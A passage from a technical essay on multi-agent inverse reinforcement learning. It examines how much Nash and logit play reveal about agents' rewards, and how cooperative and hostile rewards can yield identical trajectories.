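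The remedy is seldom usable, because an observer would need the unknown rewards to calculate all the equilibria. Even with known rewards, computing a single Nash equilibrium of a general-sum Markov game is intractable in the worst case. The observer could instead watch the agents settle into each equilibrium in turn, but a log usually covers only one. Freihaut and Ramponi accept that the requirement may be too restrictive in practice and turn to logit play, in which agents try every action.

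### Estimating the set from data

Many rewards are consistent with a single equilibrium, so an observer may prefer to report the whole feasible set instead of picking one member. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) works out how much data this takes in one-shot, two-player games. The observer sees independent rounds of play and must estimate the set closely enough that every payoff table in the true set is within ε of some table in the estimated set, and vice versa.

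For exact equilibria, no finite amount of data is enough in general to estimate the feasible reward set accurately. If a player always picks Right, its expected reward against the opponents' strategies must be at least as high as Left's, but if the player picks Left even once in a million rounds, the two must be equal. The data from these two cases is almost the same, but the feasible sets differ greatly.

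The problem becomes solvable if every action a player uses has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1 percent, about 300 rounds give a 95 percent chance of seeing a given action at least once. Once the observer knows which actions the players use, the number of rounds required grows in proportion to (n + log(1/δ))/ε², where n is the number of actions per player and δ is the permitted probability of failure.

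If the players are only within α of an equilibrium, the observer does not need a minimum probability, but for small ε the number of rounds needed grows as (n + log(1/δ))/(αε²). Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as much data. Barbara and colleagues proved that no method can improve on these rates by more than constant and logarithmic factors. They also proved that the rates are achieved by a simple method, which counts how often each player takes each action and returns every payoff table under which those frequencies are an equilibrium.

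For Markov games with a pure equilibrium, Freihaut and Ramponi give a bound that grows with the number of states times the number of joint actions, and so exponentially with the number of agents. The observer needs to see each agent act just once in each state, and nearly all the data go into estimating the transition law. The bound assumes that the observer can sample any joint action in any state, which an observer with only a log cannot do.

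These rates describe how fast the estimated set approaches the true feasible set, which does not shrink as data accumulate. In the Stag Hunt, an observer who is certain that both agents always hunt stag knows the feasible set exactly, but that set still contains the true game, both fitted games and the game in which both agents are indifferent between all outcomes. A small ε therefore doesn't mean that the observer is close to knowing the reward.

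An analyst can use the set to draw conclusions that hold for all its members, such as that agent 1 does not prefer hare when its partner hunts stag. Barbara and colleagues also argue that the set lets the analyst postpone choosing a reward and add knowledge later, for example that the game is symmetric. But symmetry would not distinguish between the games in the Stag Hunt table, since they are all symmetric.

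### Searching a known family of payoffs

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, make the computation tractable by assuming more. They suppose that the analyst knows a formula for each player's payoff, except for some parameters θ, and can query a function that returns the payoffs for any strategies. If the players' observed strategies are x, the analyst solves

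min_θ max_y Σ_i [u_i(y_i, x_-i; θ) − u_i(x; θ)]

Here u_i is player i's payoff and y_i is a strategy it might switch to. For given parameters, the maximisation finds the switch that would most increase each player's payoff if the others kept their observed strategies. The minimisation then finds parameters that make the total gain as small as possible. The total gain is zero exactly when the observed strategies form an equilibrium.

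The analyst never has to compute the equilibria of a candidate game, because x is already known. Goktas and colleagues proved that the search takes polynomial time when the players' possible gains are convex in the parameters. They extended the approach to a large class of Markov games in which a simulator supplies estimates of the payoffs, and used a version of it to forecast Spanish electricity prices more accurately than ARIMA, a standard statistical method.

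A joint trajectory contains neither the payoff formula nor the payoffs, so an analyst who has only the trajectory would have to get both from elsewhere. The search returns parameters that fit, but others may fit too. For example, if the family includes a constant game, that game makes the total gain zero whatever the players did. How much the result reveals about a player's interests therefore depends on which payoffs the formula excluded before the search.

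## What logit play reveals: rewards averaged over the other agents' policies

An observer who assumes Nash play gets only inequalities on the rewards, because an agent's choices show which actions are best but not by how much. Under logit play, an agent takes every action with positive probability, and the frequencies show how much better one action is than another, so the inequalities become equations. Freihaut and Ramponi build their treatment of logit play on a single-agent result.

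### One agent in one environment

For a single agent, write the reward as r(s,a). If the agent receives entropy bonuses, its value V(s) equals lambda times the logarithm of the sum in the logit formula's denominator. Taking logarithms of the formula therefore gives

lambda log pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Replacing Q(s,a) by the present reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and rearranging, gives

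r(s,a) = lambda log pi(a|s) + V(s) − gamma Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s')

An observer with an infinitely long record of play can determine the policy and the transition law. If the observer also knows lambda and gamma, the only unknown on the right-hand side of the equation is V.

The policy does not restrict V. Cao and colleagues proved that for any policy that gives every action positive probability, and any function V, exactly one reward makes that policy optimal with V as its value function. The formula gives the reward, so we only need to check that its value function is V. Suppose the value function exceeded V somewhere, and consider the state where the excess is largest. The excess there is a kind of average of the discounted excesses in the states that may follow, so it is at most gamma times itself. Since gamma is below 1, the excess cannot be positive. The same argument shows that the value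 function cannot be less than V in any state.

As in the formula for Nash play, the terms containing V are the shaping term for the potential −V, so shaping is the only ambiguity for one logit agent in a known environment. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward has |S||A| entries, while the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to one. This leaves |S| free numbers, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the reward can also take any value in regions that the agent's behaviour has zero probability of reaching.

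The success example shows how different the candidates can be. In it, a cooperative agent gets 1 for each step that begins in success. If the agent can enter or leave success in one step, with gamma = 0.9 and lambda = 1, it heads for success with probability 0.711 in either state. The table applies the formula to this behaviour with two choices of V.

| Step | Probability | Reward if V is 0 everywhere | Reward if V is 13.41 in success and 12.41 outside |
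|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in success | 0.711 | −0.341 | 1 |
| Leave success | 0.289 | −1.241 | 1 |
| Enter success | 0.711 | −0.341 | 0 |
| Stay outside | 0.289 | −1.241 | 0 |

The last column is the true reward. The other reward is the logarithm of the policy, so it is higher for actions the agent already takes more often. Suppose the agent presses one of two buttons, one to stay and one to move, and someone swaps the wiring. An agent with the true reward swaps buttons too and still heads for success 71.1 percent of the time, whereas an agent with the logarithmic reward keeps pressing the same buttons as before and so heads away from success 71.1 percent of the time. When V is zero, the transition law drops out of the formula, so this reward predicts the same policy in every environment, and recovering it amounts to copying the agent.

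Some methods make this choice implicitly. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used family of methods, in effect treats the value function as constant, which amounts to assuming a myopic agent.

A deadline can reveal V if the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, its reward doesn't change with time, and the observer knows what the agent receives at the end. On the last step the agent has no future to plan for, so its choices depend only on present rewards. One step earlier they also depend on the value of the next state, and the change in policy between the two steps shows how much that value affects them. In the success example with no final payment, the true reward makes the agent indifferent on its last step, so it picks each action half the time. Under the logarithmic reward, it would still pick one of them 71.1 percent of the time.

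Cao and colleagues proved that such data identify the reward up to a constant if the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps from the start, and if different action sequences lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits. The first condition fails if, for example, play alternates between two groups of states. Adding c to every reward in one group and subtracting c/gamma in the other then cancels out over each pair of steps. The observer also needs many runs with the same deadline, since a single run shows each stage only once.

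### The same equation with other agents present

When the other agents keep to fixed policies q(b|s), the single-agent equation applies without change to agent i's reduced problem:

Σ_b q(b|s) r_i(s,a,b) = lambda log pi_i(a|s) + V_i(s) − gamma Σ_s' P^q(s'|s,a) V_i(s')

This is the central equation in Freihaut and Ramponi's account of logit play. Its left side is the averaged reward r_i^q(s,a). The observer can calculate everything on the right except V_i, so the behaviour determines the averaged reward up to shaping. In a one-shot game, the last term disappears and V_i is a single number, so the averaged reward is identified up to a constant, as Bergerault and colleagues state for a follower responding to a leader's fixed policy.

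The equation does not determine how the average divides among the others' joint actions. An observer can construct a consistent reward by freely choosing V_i and agent i's rewards against all but one of those joint actions, then solving the equation for the reward against the remaining one. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that this procedure yields all the feasible rewards and no others.

In the running example, let x be agent 1's gain from picking Left instead of Right when its partner picks Left, and y the same gain when its partner picks Right. Agent 1 wants to match, so x is 2 and y is −2. From its behaviour at temperature 1 against the partner who picks Left 70 percent of the time, the observer learns only that

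0.7x + 0.3y = 0.8

The table shows three solutions and the probability of Left that each predicts against other partners.

| Agent 1's reward | x | y | Partner picks Left 70% of the time | Partner always picks Left | Partner always picks Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to match (true) | 2 | −2 | 0.690 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Likes Left, ignores partner | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| Wants to mismatch | −1 | 5 | 0.690 | 0.269 | 0.993 |

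All three reward functions perfectly fit an unlimited record of play with the first partner. With a partner who always picks Right, their predictions for how often the agent picks Left range from almost never to almost always. Knowing the temperature doesn't help, since the calculation already assumes it is known.

### Counting what stays hidden

Let |B| be the number of joint actions available to the others. Agent i's reward then has |S||A||B| entries, but its policy still supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent equations. The number of independent ways to change the reward without changing the agent's policy is therefore

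|S||A||B| − |S|(|A| − 1) = |S||A|(|B| − 1) + |S|

The |S| at the end is the shaping ambiguity that also arises with a single agent. The rest comes from averaging, because for each state and each of agent i's own actions, its rewards can change in |B| − 1 independent ways that average to zero over b.

| Setting | Reward entries for one agent | Equations | Hidden by averaging | Hidden by shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
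| One agent, two states, two actions | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two agents, one state, two actions each | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two agents, two states, two actions each | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Five agents, one state, four actions each | 1,024 | 3 | 1,020 | 1 |

Liu and Lin work through the case with two agents and two states. They likewise find that a single rival policy gives two equations for eight payoff entries, which leaves six directions unidentified. One of these is the constant that nobody can recover from choices.

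In the last row's game, a pure Nash equilibrium leaves 1,020 of an agent's 1,024 rewards unconstrained. Under logit play, no reward can vary freely on its own, because the other agents sometimes play every joint action, so every reward enters an average. But there are still only three equations, which determine three weighted sums of the rewards.

A general rule covers both kinds of hidden change. Suppose someone adds d_i(s,a,b) to agent i's reward. The agent's logit response to q stays the same exactly when some potential Φ_i satisfies, for every state and action,

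Σ_b q(b|s) d_i(s,a,b) = gamma Σ_s' P^q(s'|s,a) Φ_i(s') − Φ_i(s)

The change in reward, averaged over the other agents' policies, must be a shaping term. The averaged-reward equations for the old and new rewards contain the same policy, so subtracting one from the other cancels the logarithms and leaves only the difference between the two value functions. The converse follows from applying the theorem of Cao and colleagues to the reduced problem.

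A change to agent 1's reward can leave its behaviour the same without being a shaping term. In the running example, suppose we add 3 to agent 1's reward when both agents pick Left, and subtract 7 when agent 1 picks Left and its partner picks Right. If the partner picks Left 70 percent of the time, the average change to agent 1's reward for Left is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0, so agent 1 behaves as before. If the partner picks Left 60 percent of the time, the average change is −1 and agent 1 picks Left less often. A shaping term would have left agent 1's behaviour unchanged in both cases.

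In Liu and Lin's economic version, a firm's payoff from entering a market may be high when its rival is in and low when its rival is out, or it may not depend on the rival at all. The firm's entry decisions look the same in both cases if the average payoff under the rival's policy is the same. Liu and Lin separate this ambiguity from the one caused by shaping because data from new rival policies remove the first, while removing the second requires data from a new transition law.

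### Whether logit equilibria are unique

*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) proves that the equilibrium is unique in a class of network games whenever every agent's temperature is positive. In these games, each agent plays a two-player game with each of its neighbours, using the same action in all of them, and some positively weighted sum of all the agents' payoffs is always zero. Freihaut and Ramponi cite the paper for their view that entropy bonuses make the equilibrium unique, but the theorem covers a much narrower class of games than their view does.

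The cooperative version of the running example is a counterexample to the general claim. Define an agent's imbalance as the probability that it picks Left minus the probability that it picks Right. If its partner has imbalance m, Left is worth m to the agent and Right is worth −m. The logit formula then gives the agent an imbalance of tanh(m/lambda), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 with a slope of 1 at zero.

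In equilibrium both agents must have the same imbalance. If agent 1 leaned further towards Left than agent 2, then agent 2, responding to the stronger lean, would end up leaning further than agent 1, which is a contradiction. So every equilibrium solves

m = tanh(m/lambda)

Zero is always a solution. At temperatures of 1 or more it is the only one, because the curve on the right never rises faster than the line on the left. At temperatures below 1, the curve is steeper than the line at zero and must cross it again on each side.

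| Temperature | Probability of Left for both agents, in each equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.238, 0.5 or 0.762 |
| 0.5 | 0.021, 0.5 or 0.979 |

With the hostile agent 2, zero is the only solution at every temperature. If agent 1 leaned towards Left, agent 2 would lean towards Right to avoid matching, and agent 1 would then lean towards Right too. This agrees with the theorem, since the hostile game is zero-sum. The solution is also unique in two-player zero-sum Markov games with entropy bonuses, the setting of *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026).

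In other games, a unique logit equilibrium generally requires a high temperature, at which agents respond only weakly to each other. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) studies learners whose resting points are logit equilibria. In games with several Nash equilibria, it finds three resting points below critical temperatures and one above them. Some games with a single Nash equilibrium also have several resting points if the two agents' temperatures differ. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) reports simulations of games with many actions, in which learning can settle at several points when the temperature is low and the agents' payoffs are positively correlated. The critical temperature rises with the correlation, so uniqueness is least safe to assume for teammates with shared goals.

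The Stag Hunt behaves in the same way. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for stag, 1 each for hare, nothing for a mismatch), it has three logit equilibria at temperature 0.25, in which the hunters choose stag with probability 0.03, 0.13 and almost 1. At temperature 0.5 only one remains, with a stag probability of 0.997. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) describes how equilibria can disappear suddenly like this. If either agent explores enough, learning moves to the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is the safer one when each agent is unsure what the other will do. In this game, that equilibrium is stag.

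McKelvey and Palfrey showed that logit equilibria select one Nash equilibrium in almost every game, which may have encouraged the belief that the logit equilibrium is unique. The selection starts at a high temperature, where there is only one logit equilibrium, and follows that equilibrium continuously as the temperature falls. But other logit equilibria can appear at lower temperatures, and the agents may be playing one of those.

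The averaged-reward equation holds at every logit equilibrium, but when a game has several, the average the observer gets depends on which one the agents play. In the cooperative game at temperature 0.5, agents who mostly pick Left reveal 0.979x + 0.021y, while agents who pick each side half the time reveal 0.5x + 0.5y.

It also makes pooled records misleading. Suppose half the episodes in a log come from pairs at the mostly-Left equilibrium and half from pairs at the mostly-Right one. Each agent then picks Left half the time overall. An observer who assumed a single equilibrium would conclude that agent 1's averaged gain from Left is zero, even though the agents match in 95.8 percent of rounds. That match rate is a warning sign, because agents who randomise independently at 50 percent would match only half the time. The observer should therefore check for correlated actions before estimating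 any policy from pooled frequencies.

### Rewards recovered from Nash and from logit play

Freihaut and Ramponi also ran their 10,000-repetition experiment on the X-or-Y game with logit play in place of Nash play. They computed a logit equilibrium by repeatedly updating each agent's policy against the other's until neither changed, and then fitted a reward to it as before.

The rewards fitted to logit play created no new pure equilibria, unlike those fitted to Nash play. They also correlated more strongly with the true rewards, both in value (Pearson) and in rank (Spearman). The paper shows these results as bar charts without giving the numbers.

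Freihaut and Ramponi offer two explanations. The first is that logit agents try every action and so reveal more about their rewards. The second is that logit play removes the problem of choosing among several equilibria. The second explanation cannot be right in general, even for their own game. When agents 1 and 2 get first-step rewards of 3 and 2 for matching on X, and 2 and 3 for matching on Y, the game has more than one logit equilibrium at temperature 1. The agents choose X with probabilities 0.88 and 0.80 in one equilibrium, and 0.20 and 0.12 in another.

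The better correlation also depends on the algorithm's unspecified rule for choosing among rewards that fit the data equally well. The three rewards in the earlier table fit agent 1's behaviour equally well, but if each is written so that its values for Left and Right are equal and opposite, their Pearson correlations with the true reward are 1, 0 and −0.83. Choosing small rewards, for instance, would avoid many of the stranger candidates.

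A reward fitted to logit play can also introduce new equilibria. In the cooperative game at temperature 0.9, both agents pick Left 76.2 percent of the time, so the observer learns that 0.762x + 0.238y is about 1.05 for each agent. The true values, x = 2 and y = −2, satisfy this, but so do x = −1 and y = 7.62. Under the second pair each agent prefers to mismatch, so the fitted game's pure equilibria are the two mismatches, whereas the true game's are the two matches.

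The fitted game also has a new logit equilibrium, in which one agent picks Left 99.8 percent of the time and the other picks it 25.2 percent of the time. Agents trained on the fitted rewards could settle into that equilibrium and fail to match about three quarters of the time. So the experiment is evidence that logit data help a particular algorithm in a simple game, but the averaged-reward equation by itself still allows a coordination game to turn into its opposite.

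### How randomness affects the data needed

The formula for constructing feasible rewards divides by q(b|s), the probability that the other agents play joint action b in state s. If they rarely play b, a small error in the averaged reward becomes a large error in the reward against b. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples therefore grows with |S||A||B|/(ε²Δ⁴), where ε is the permitted error and Δ is the smallest probability with which either agent takes any action. Halving Δ multiplies the bound by 16. Like their bound for Nash play, this one requires that the observer can sample any joint action in any state.

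A small lambda makes Δ small, contrary to the suggestion that it can keep Δ large, because an agent at low temperature almost never takes its worse actions. When Left is worth 0.8 more than Right, an agent at temperature 0.1 picks Right about once in 3,000 rounds, which makes 1/Δ⁴ about 8 × 10¹³.

That bound is a worst case for the whole problem, and estimating the averaged gain in a one-shot game takes far less data. To estimate the 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1, an observer who knows lambda needs roughly the following number of rounds.

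| Temperature | Probability of Left | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9997 | 3,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.935 | 150 |
| 1 | 0.690 | 470 |
| 10 | 0.520 | 40,000 |

A few hundred rounds are enough to measure the average, unless the agent is so consistent that it seldom chooses the alternative or so random that it barely responds to its rewards. More rounds with the same partner will never separate x from y.

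## How cooperative and hostile rewards produce the same trajectories

An agent's play with one partner can fit both rewards that favour the partner and rewards that oppose it. "Hostile" has two meanings here, and we can learn more from behaviour about one than about the other.

An agent has hostile preferences if, for a given action of its own, it gets more reward when its teammate gets less. It has hostile incentives if the actions that raise its own expected reward lower its teammate's. A footballer who hopes the captain has a bad season but earns a bonus for every pass to the captain has hostile preferences and helpful incentives. A footballer who wishes the captain well but earns a bonus for every shot has friendly preferences, but an incentive to shoot when a pass would serve the captain better.

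An agent's preferences about what others do affect its play only if they change the average value of its own actions, including the value of the states those actions lead to. Each of the five constructions below changes agent 2's attitude to agent 1 without changing the joint trajectories. Throughout, r(a,b) is agent 1's reward when it plays a and agent 2 plays b.

### Indifference

In the running example, agent 1 gets 1 if the picks match and −1 if they differ. Agent 2 gets the same reward if it is cooperative and the negative of that reward if it is hostile. If each agent picks Left half the time, Left and Right both have an expected reward of zero for each agent in either game. Neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium of both games. As the previous section showed, it is also a logit equilibrium of both games at every temperature, and the only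 one at temperatures of 1 or more. In both games, each of the four possible pairs of picks makes up a quarter of the record.

Cooperative agents at such temperatures match no more often than chance, and even an endless record of their play looks exactly like matching pennies.

The same thing happens in many games with more actions. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) calls a game normalised if each player's payoffs add up to zero over its own actions, whatever the other players do. It proves that uniformly random play is an equilibrium of every normalised common-interest game and every normalised zero-sum game. Suppose a searcher checks one of ten rooms each hour while another person waits in one of them. If both choose rooms at random, the searcher succeeds one time in ten, and an observer can't tell from the record whether the other person is hiding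 or hoping to be found.

A complete reversal of an agent's reward stays hidden only if the agent is indifferent in this way. Suppose a logit agent 2 would follow the same policy pi_2 with some reward and with its negative. The averaged-reward equation from the previous section holds in both cases, with two different value functions. Adding the two equations cancels the rewards. If U is the sum of the value functions and q is agent 1's policy, this leaves

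0 = 2 lambda log pi_2(b|s) + U(s) − gamma Σ_s' P^q(s'|s,b) U(s')

This is the equation for an agent with temperature 2 lambda and a reward of zero everywhere. Such an agent maximises only its entropy bonuses, so if it has the same number of actions in every state, it chooses uniformly at random. If the two versions have different temperatures, the sum of those temperatures replaces 2 lambda and the result is the same. A similar result holds for Nash play. A policy that is optimal for both a reward and its negative earns both the most and the least the agent could get, so every policy must earn the same.

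This construction works only if agent 1 favours neither side, because otherwise agent 2 has a reason to prefer one action. If agent 2 clearly favours an action, exactly reversing its reward would change its behaviour, but a hostile reward need not be an exact reversal.

### A private incentive

Suppose agent 1 picks Left 90 percent of the time. Let u(b) be the average cooperative reward r when agent 2 plays b. Then u is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for Left and −0.8 for Right. Give agent 2 the reward −r(a,b) + 2u(b) instead. The first term rewards agent 2 for picking differently from agent 1, and the second depends only on agent 2's own action.

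| Agent 1, agent 2 | Cooperative reward r | Private incentive 2u | Hostile reward −r + 2u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, Left | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Right, Left | −1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Left, Right | −1 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| Right, Right | 1 | −1.6 | −2.6 |

Under the hostile reward, agent 2 gets 2 less when the picks match than when they differ, whichever action it takes. Yet its average reward is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 0.8 for Left and −0.8 for Right, the same as under the cooperative reward. At temperature 1, agent 2 therefore picks Left 83.2 percent of the time in both cases. If agent 1's temperature is about 0.60, its logit response is to pick Left 90 percent of the time, and both games are in equilibrium.

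Like the first footballer, this agent 2 has hostile preferences but helpful incentives. It wants agent 1 to fail, but its private reason to pick Left is so strong that it usually matches agent 1 anyway.

Nothing is special about the number 2 in this formula. For any number k, the reward

k r(a,b) + (1 − k) u(b)

has the same average, u(b). At k = 1 the agent is cooperative, at k = 0 it has no interest in agent 1's success, and at k = −10 it is ten times as hostile as the agent in the table. The record fits every value of k equally well. The formula works in a Markov game too, with u computed separately in each state, because neither the averaged reward nor the averaged transitions change.

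The construction also works in reverse. If agent 2 has the reward r − 2u(b), it wants agent 1 to succeed but behaves exactly as it would with the reward −r. Harmful behaviour is therefore no better evidence of an agent's preferences than helpful behaviour is.

The construction depends on agent 1's policy, because u depends on the 90 percent figure. It also requires a private incentive that the observer cannot rule out. If the observer knew that agent 2 had no reason to prefer Left except to match or avoid agent 1, only one value of k would fit.

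### Goodwill and malice that an agent cannot act on

An own-action-independent term is a part of an agent's reward that depends on the other agents' actions but not on the agent's own. For example, someone who watches a match at home and hopes for a goal has such a reward. In a game with one state, the term raises or lowers the value of all the agent's actions equally, so it changes neither best responses nor logit responses, whatever policies the others follow. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even an observer who can pay the agents for their actions cannot identify such a term.

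Hwang and Rey-Bellet call two games strategically equivalent if they differ only by such terms. Some games are strategically equivalent both to a game in which all players receive the same payoff and to a zero-sum game. With two players, these are the games in which each player's payoff is the sum of one term that depends only on their own action and another that depends only on the other player's action.

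Some versions of the prisoner's dilemma qualify, such as one in which each of two players can give or keep, and giving lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. The table compares this game with two others.

| Player 1, player 2 | Gift game | Shared interests | Opposed interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give, Give | 2, 2 | −2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Give, Keep | −1, 3 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
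| Keep, Give | 3, −1 | −1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Keep, Keep | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In all three games, giving lowers the giver's reward by exactly 1 whatever the other player does. Best-responding players therefore always keep, and logit players at temperature 1 give 26.9 percent of the time. An observer cannot tell from any record of play which game the players are in, whoever their partners are.

An observer trying to identify hostile incentives could know exactly how much player 1 gains by keeping instead of giving, but not whether keeping hurts player 2. When player 1 keeps, player 2 loses 3 in the gift game and 1 in the game of opposed interests, but gains 1 in the game of shared interests. The harm depends on how player 2's reward varies with player 1's action, which player 2's own choices need not reveal.

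The observer also can't tell whether the outcome is good for the players. If both keep, they reach the best possible outcome under shared interests, but in the gift game both would have been better off giving. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) shows that a game's Nash equilibria can be made to coincide with its Pareto-optimal outcomes, those in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, by changing only the terms in each player's reward that don't depend on that player's own action.

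With three or more players, the conditions are less restrictive. Hwang and Rey-Bellet give the example of three firms whose outputs push down a common price. When firms 1 and 2 both produce, each reduces the other's revenue by the same amount. Firm 3's output does not affect this loss, so adding any multiple of it to firm 3's payoff does not change firm 3's incentives. If firm 3 bears the same loss, all three firms want to avoid it. If firm 3 instead gains twice that amount, the payoffs from this interaction add up to zero. Doing the same for the other pairs, and for the parts of profit that depend on one firm's output alone, turns the whole market into either a game of shared interests or a zero-sum game, with the same output decisions in both.

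The running example does not have this property. Picking Left raises a cooperative agent 2's reward by 2 if agent 1 picks Left and lowers it by 2 if agent 1 picks Right. Adding a term that does not depend on agent 2's own action cannot change either difference, so it cannot turn the cooperative reward into the hostile one.

With several states, an agent may be able to help or harm its teammate by steering towards states where the teammate does well or badly. Suppose agent 1 can collect a prize in either of two rooms, and agent 2 decides only which room they use next. Each time agent 1 collects the prize, agent 2 receives a reward of 1 if it is friendly and −1 if it is hostile. Agent 1 collects the prize in 80 percent of steps in the first room and 30 percent in the second. The difference in expected reward to agent 2 between the rooms is therefore 0.5, or 0.45 after discounting at gamma =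 0.9. At temperature 1, a friendly agent 2 chooses the first room 61.1 percent of the time, and a hostile one 38.9 percent.

If agent 1 instead collected the prize half the time in both rooms, agent 2 would have no reason to prefer either room, and its attitude would be hidden again. Liu and Lin show that this holds in general. A reward term that doesn't depend on the agent's own action affects its choices only through the value of future states. If the term's average under the other agents' policies is the same in every state, it therefore stays hidden under every transition law. It also stays hidden if the agent's actions don't affect which states follow.

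Even when such a term affects behaviour, the effect may be small if the agent heavily discounts future rewards. Liu and Lin show that the term changes the difference between two actions' values by at most 2 gamma/(1 − gamma) times its size, where gamma is the discount factor. This bound is 18 times the term's size when gamma is 0.9, but only 0.22 times when gamma is 0.1.

### States that the record never reaches

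An agent's reward in a state can affect the observed trajectories through what the agent does there and through its efforts to reach or avoid that state. If play never reaches the state and the agent can't influence whether it does, the trajectories are consistent with any reward there.

Suppose agent 1 has the only key to a vault, and handing it over would lower agent 1's reward by 3. With the key, a cooperative agent 2 would then raise agent 1's reward by 2, while a hostile agent 2 would lower it by another 2. Agent 1 does better by keeping the key in both cases, by 1 or by 5, so under Nash play it never hands the key over. Agent 2 can't enter the vault without the key, so its reward inside doesn't affect what it does outside. The trajectory is therefore the same whether agent 2 would help or steal. A hostile agent 2 can have hostile incentives here as well as hostile preferences, but it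 never gets the chance to act on them.

The construction is weaker if agent 2 can enter the vault without help. If agent 2 never does so, the observer can infer an upper limit on the reward agent 2 would expect inside, because a thief who would profit from entering would have done so.

Logit play also weakens the construction, because agent 1 then occasionally hands over the key. At temperature 0.2, and assuming agent 1 has no choices to consider after the handover, it would hand over the key about once in 150 opportunities if agent 2 were cooperative and once in 72 billion if agent 2 were hostile. Thousands of opportunities without a handover would therefore suggest that agent 1 expects to be robbed.

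But this inference requires knowing the handover's direct penalty to agent 1. If the penalty were 7 instead of 3, agent 1 would lose 5 overall by handing the key to a cooperative agent 2. It would also lose 5 by handing the key to a hostile agent 2 with a penalty of 3, so it would be equally cautious in both cases. An endless record would eventually show what agent 2 does with the key, but no real record would be long enough.

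Freihaut and Ramponi stress the advantage that logit agents try every action. But even an unlimited record is guaranteed to cover only the states that the transition law allows, and a finite record may miss some of those. Suppose an emergency has a one-in-a-million chance of arising at each step, and agent 2 would abandon agent 1 if it did. A log of a million steps has a 37 percent chance of containing no emergency.

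### A planner who maximises the total

Sometimes a central planner chooses the actions instead of the agents themselves, as when a head office directs several departments. If the planner maximises the sum of the agents' rewards, the observer can learn at most that sum, subject to the usual single-agent ambiguities.

Suppose both agents have reward r, so that they want the same thing and their total reward is 2r. If their rewards are instead 3r and −r, agent 2 wants the opposite of what agent 1 wants, but the total is still 2r. The planner therefore behaves identically in both cases, whether it always picks the best joint action or follows a logit response. Any other reward r₂ for agent 2 would also fit this behaviour, as long as agent 1's reward were 2r − r₂.

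In the running example, a planner with temperature 1 makes the picks match 98.2 percent of the time while choosing Left and Right equally often. As with the pooled records in the previous section, this high match rate shows that the picks are not independent. But a planner that always chose Left for both agents would leave the same record as two cooperative agents at a Nash equilibrium. We could not tell from that record whether a planner existed or, if one did, whether agent 2 liked the result.

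Garrido-Merchán points out that when agents share a reward, a planner can treat their game as a single decision problem over joint actions. Independent agents can't do this, because they may aim for different optimal joint actions.

Removing the planner could reveal agent 2's attitude. At temperature 0.5, two agents with reward r could settle into matching 95.8 percent of the time, whereas agents with rewards 3r and −r would match only half the time. Changing the planner's weights could also reveal it. If agent 2's reward counted four times as much as agent 1's, the weighted sum would be 5r for the first pair and −r for the second, so the planner would start making the second pair mismatch. But if agent 2's weight is less than three times agent 1's, the weighted sum is a positive multiple of r for both pairs, so a planner that always takes the best joint action behaves as before.

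*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, 2010), one of the earliest papers on the subject, assumes a planner of this kind. In its example, four agents control the traffic signals at four intersections, and a central controller maximises a weighted sum of their rewards. The individual rewards enter the paper's optimality conditions only through that sum.

To recover the agents' rewards separately, Natarajan and colleagues assume equal weights and give each agent its own states and actions, then solve a single-agent problem for each intersection. This also makes the computation feasible, because each intersection has only 81 states while the four together have about 43 million. But the divided problem cannot represent an agent that is rewarded when traffic builds up at a neighbouring intersection, so the method rules out hostile preferences by assumption.

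Their experiment used about 15,000 state-action pairs per agent, generated by hand-written rules such as giving priority to a direction with heavy traffic. The learned controller matched these rules increasingly well and then improved on them. This is evidence that the method can produce good traffic control, but it cannot show that the method recovers each agent's true reward, because the rules were not derived from any rewards. *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014) also notes that the approach doesn't deal with competing agents or use a game-theoretic model.

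### Members' preferences and group choices

Economists have studied a version of the planner problem in which the group is a household. Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior*, suppose that an observer knows what a household would buy at any prices, but not what each member wants. They assume the household's choices are efficient, meaning that no affordable alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. The household then acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with weights that may change with prices.

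They prove that this is not enough to identify the members' preferences, even if the observer knows that all the goods are shared. For two members with utilities U_1 and U_2, their construction replaces these with

W_1 = U_1 − ε U_2

W_2 = U_2 − ε U_1

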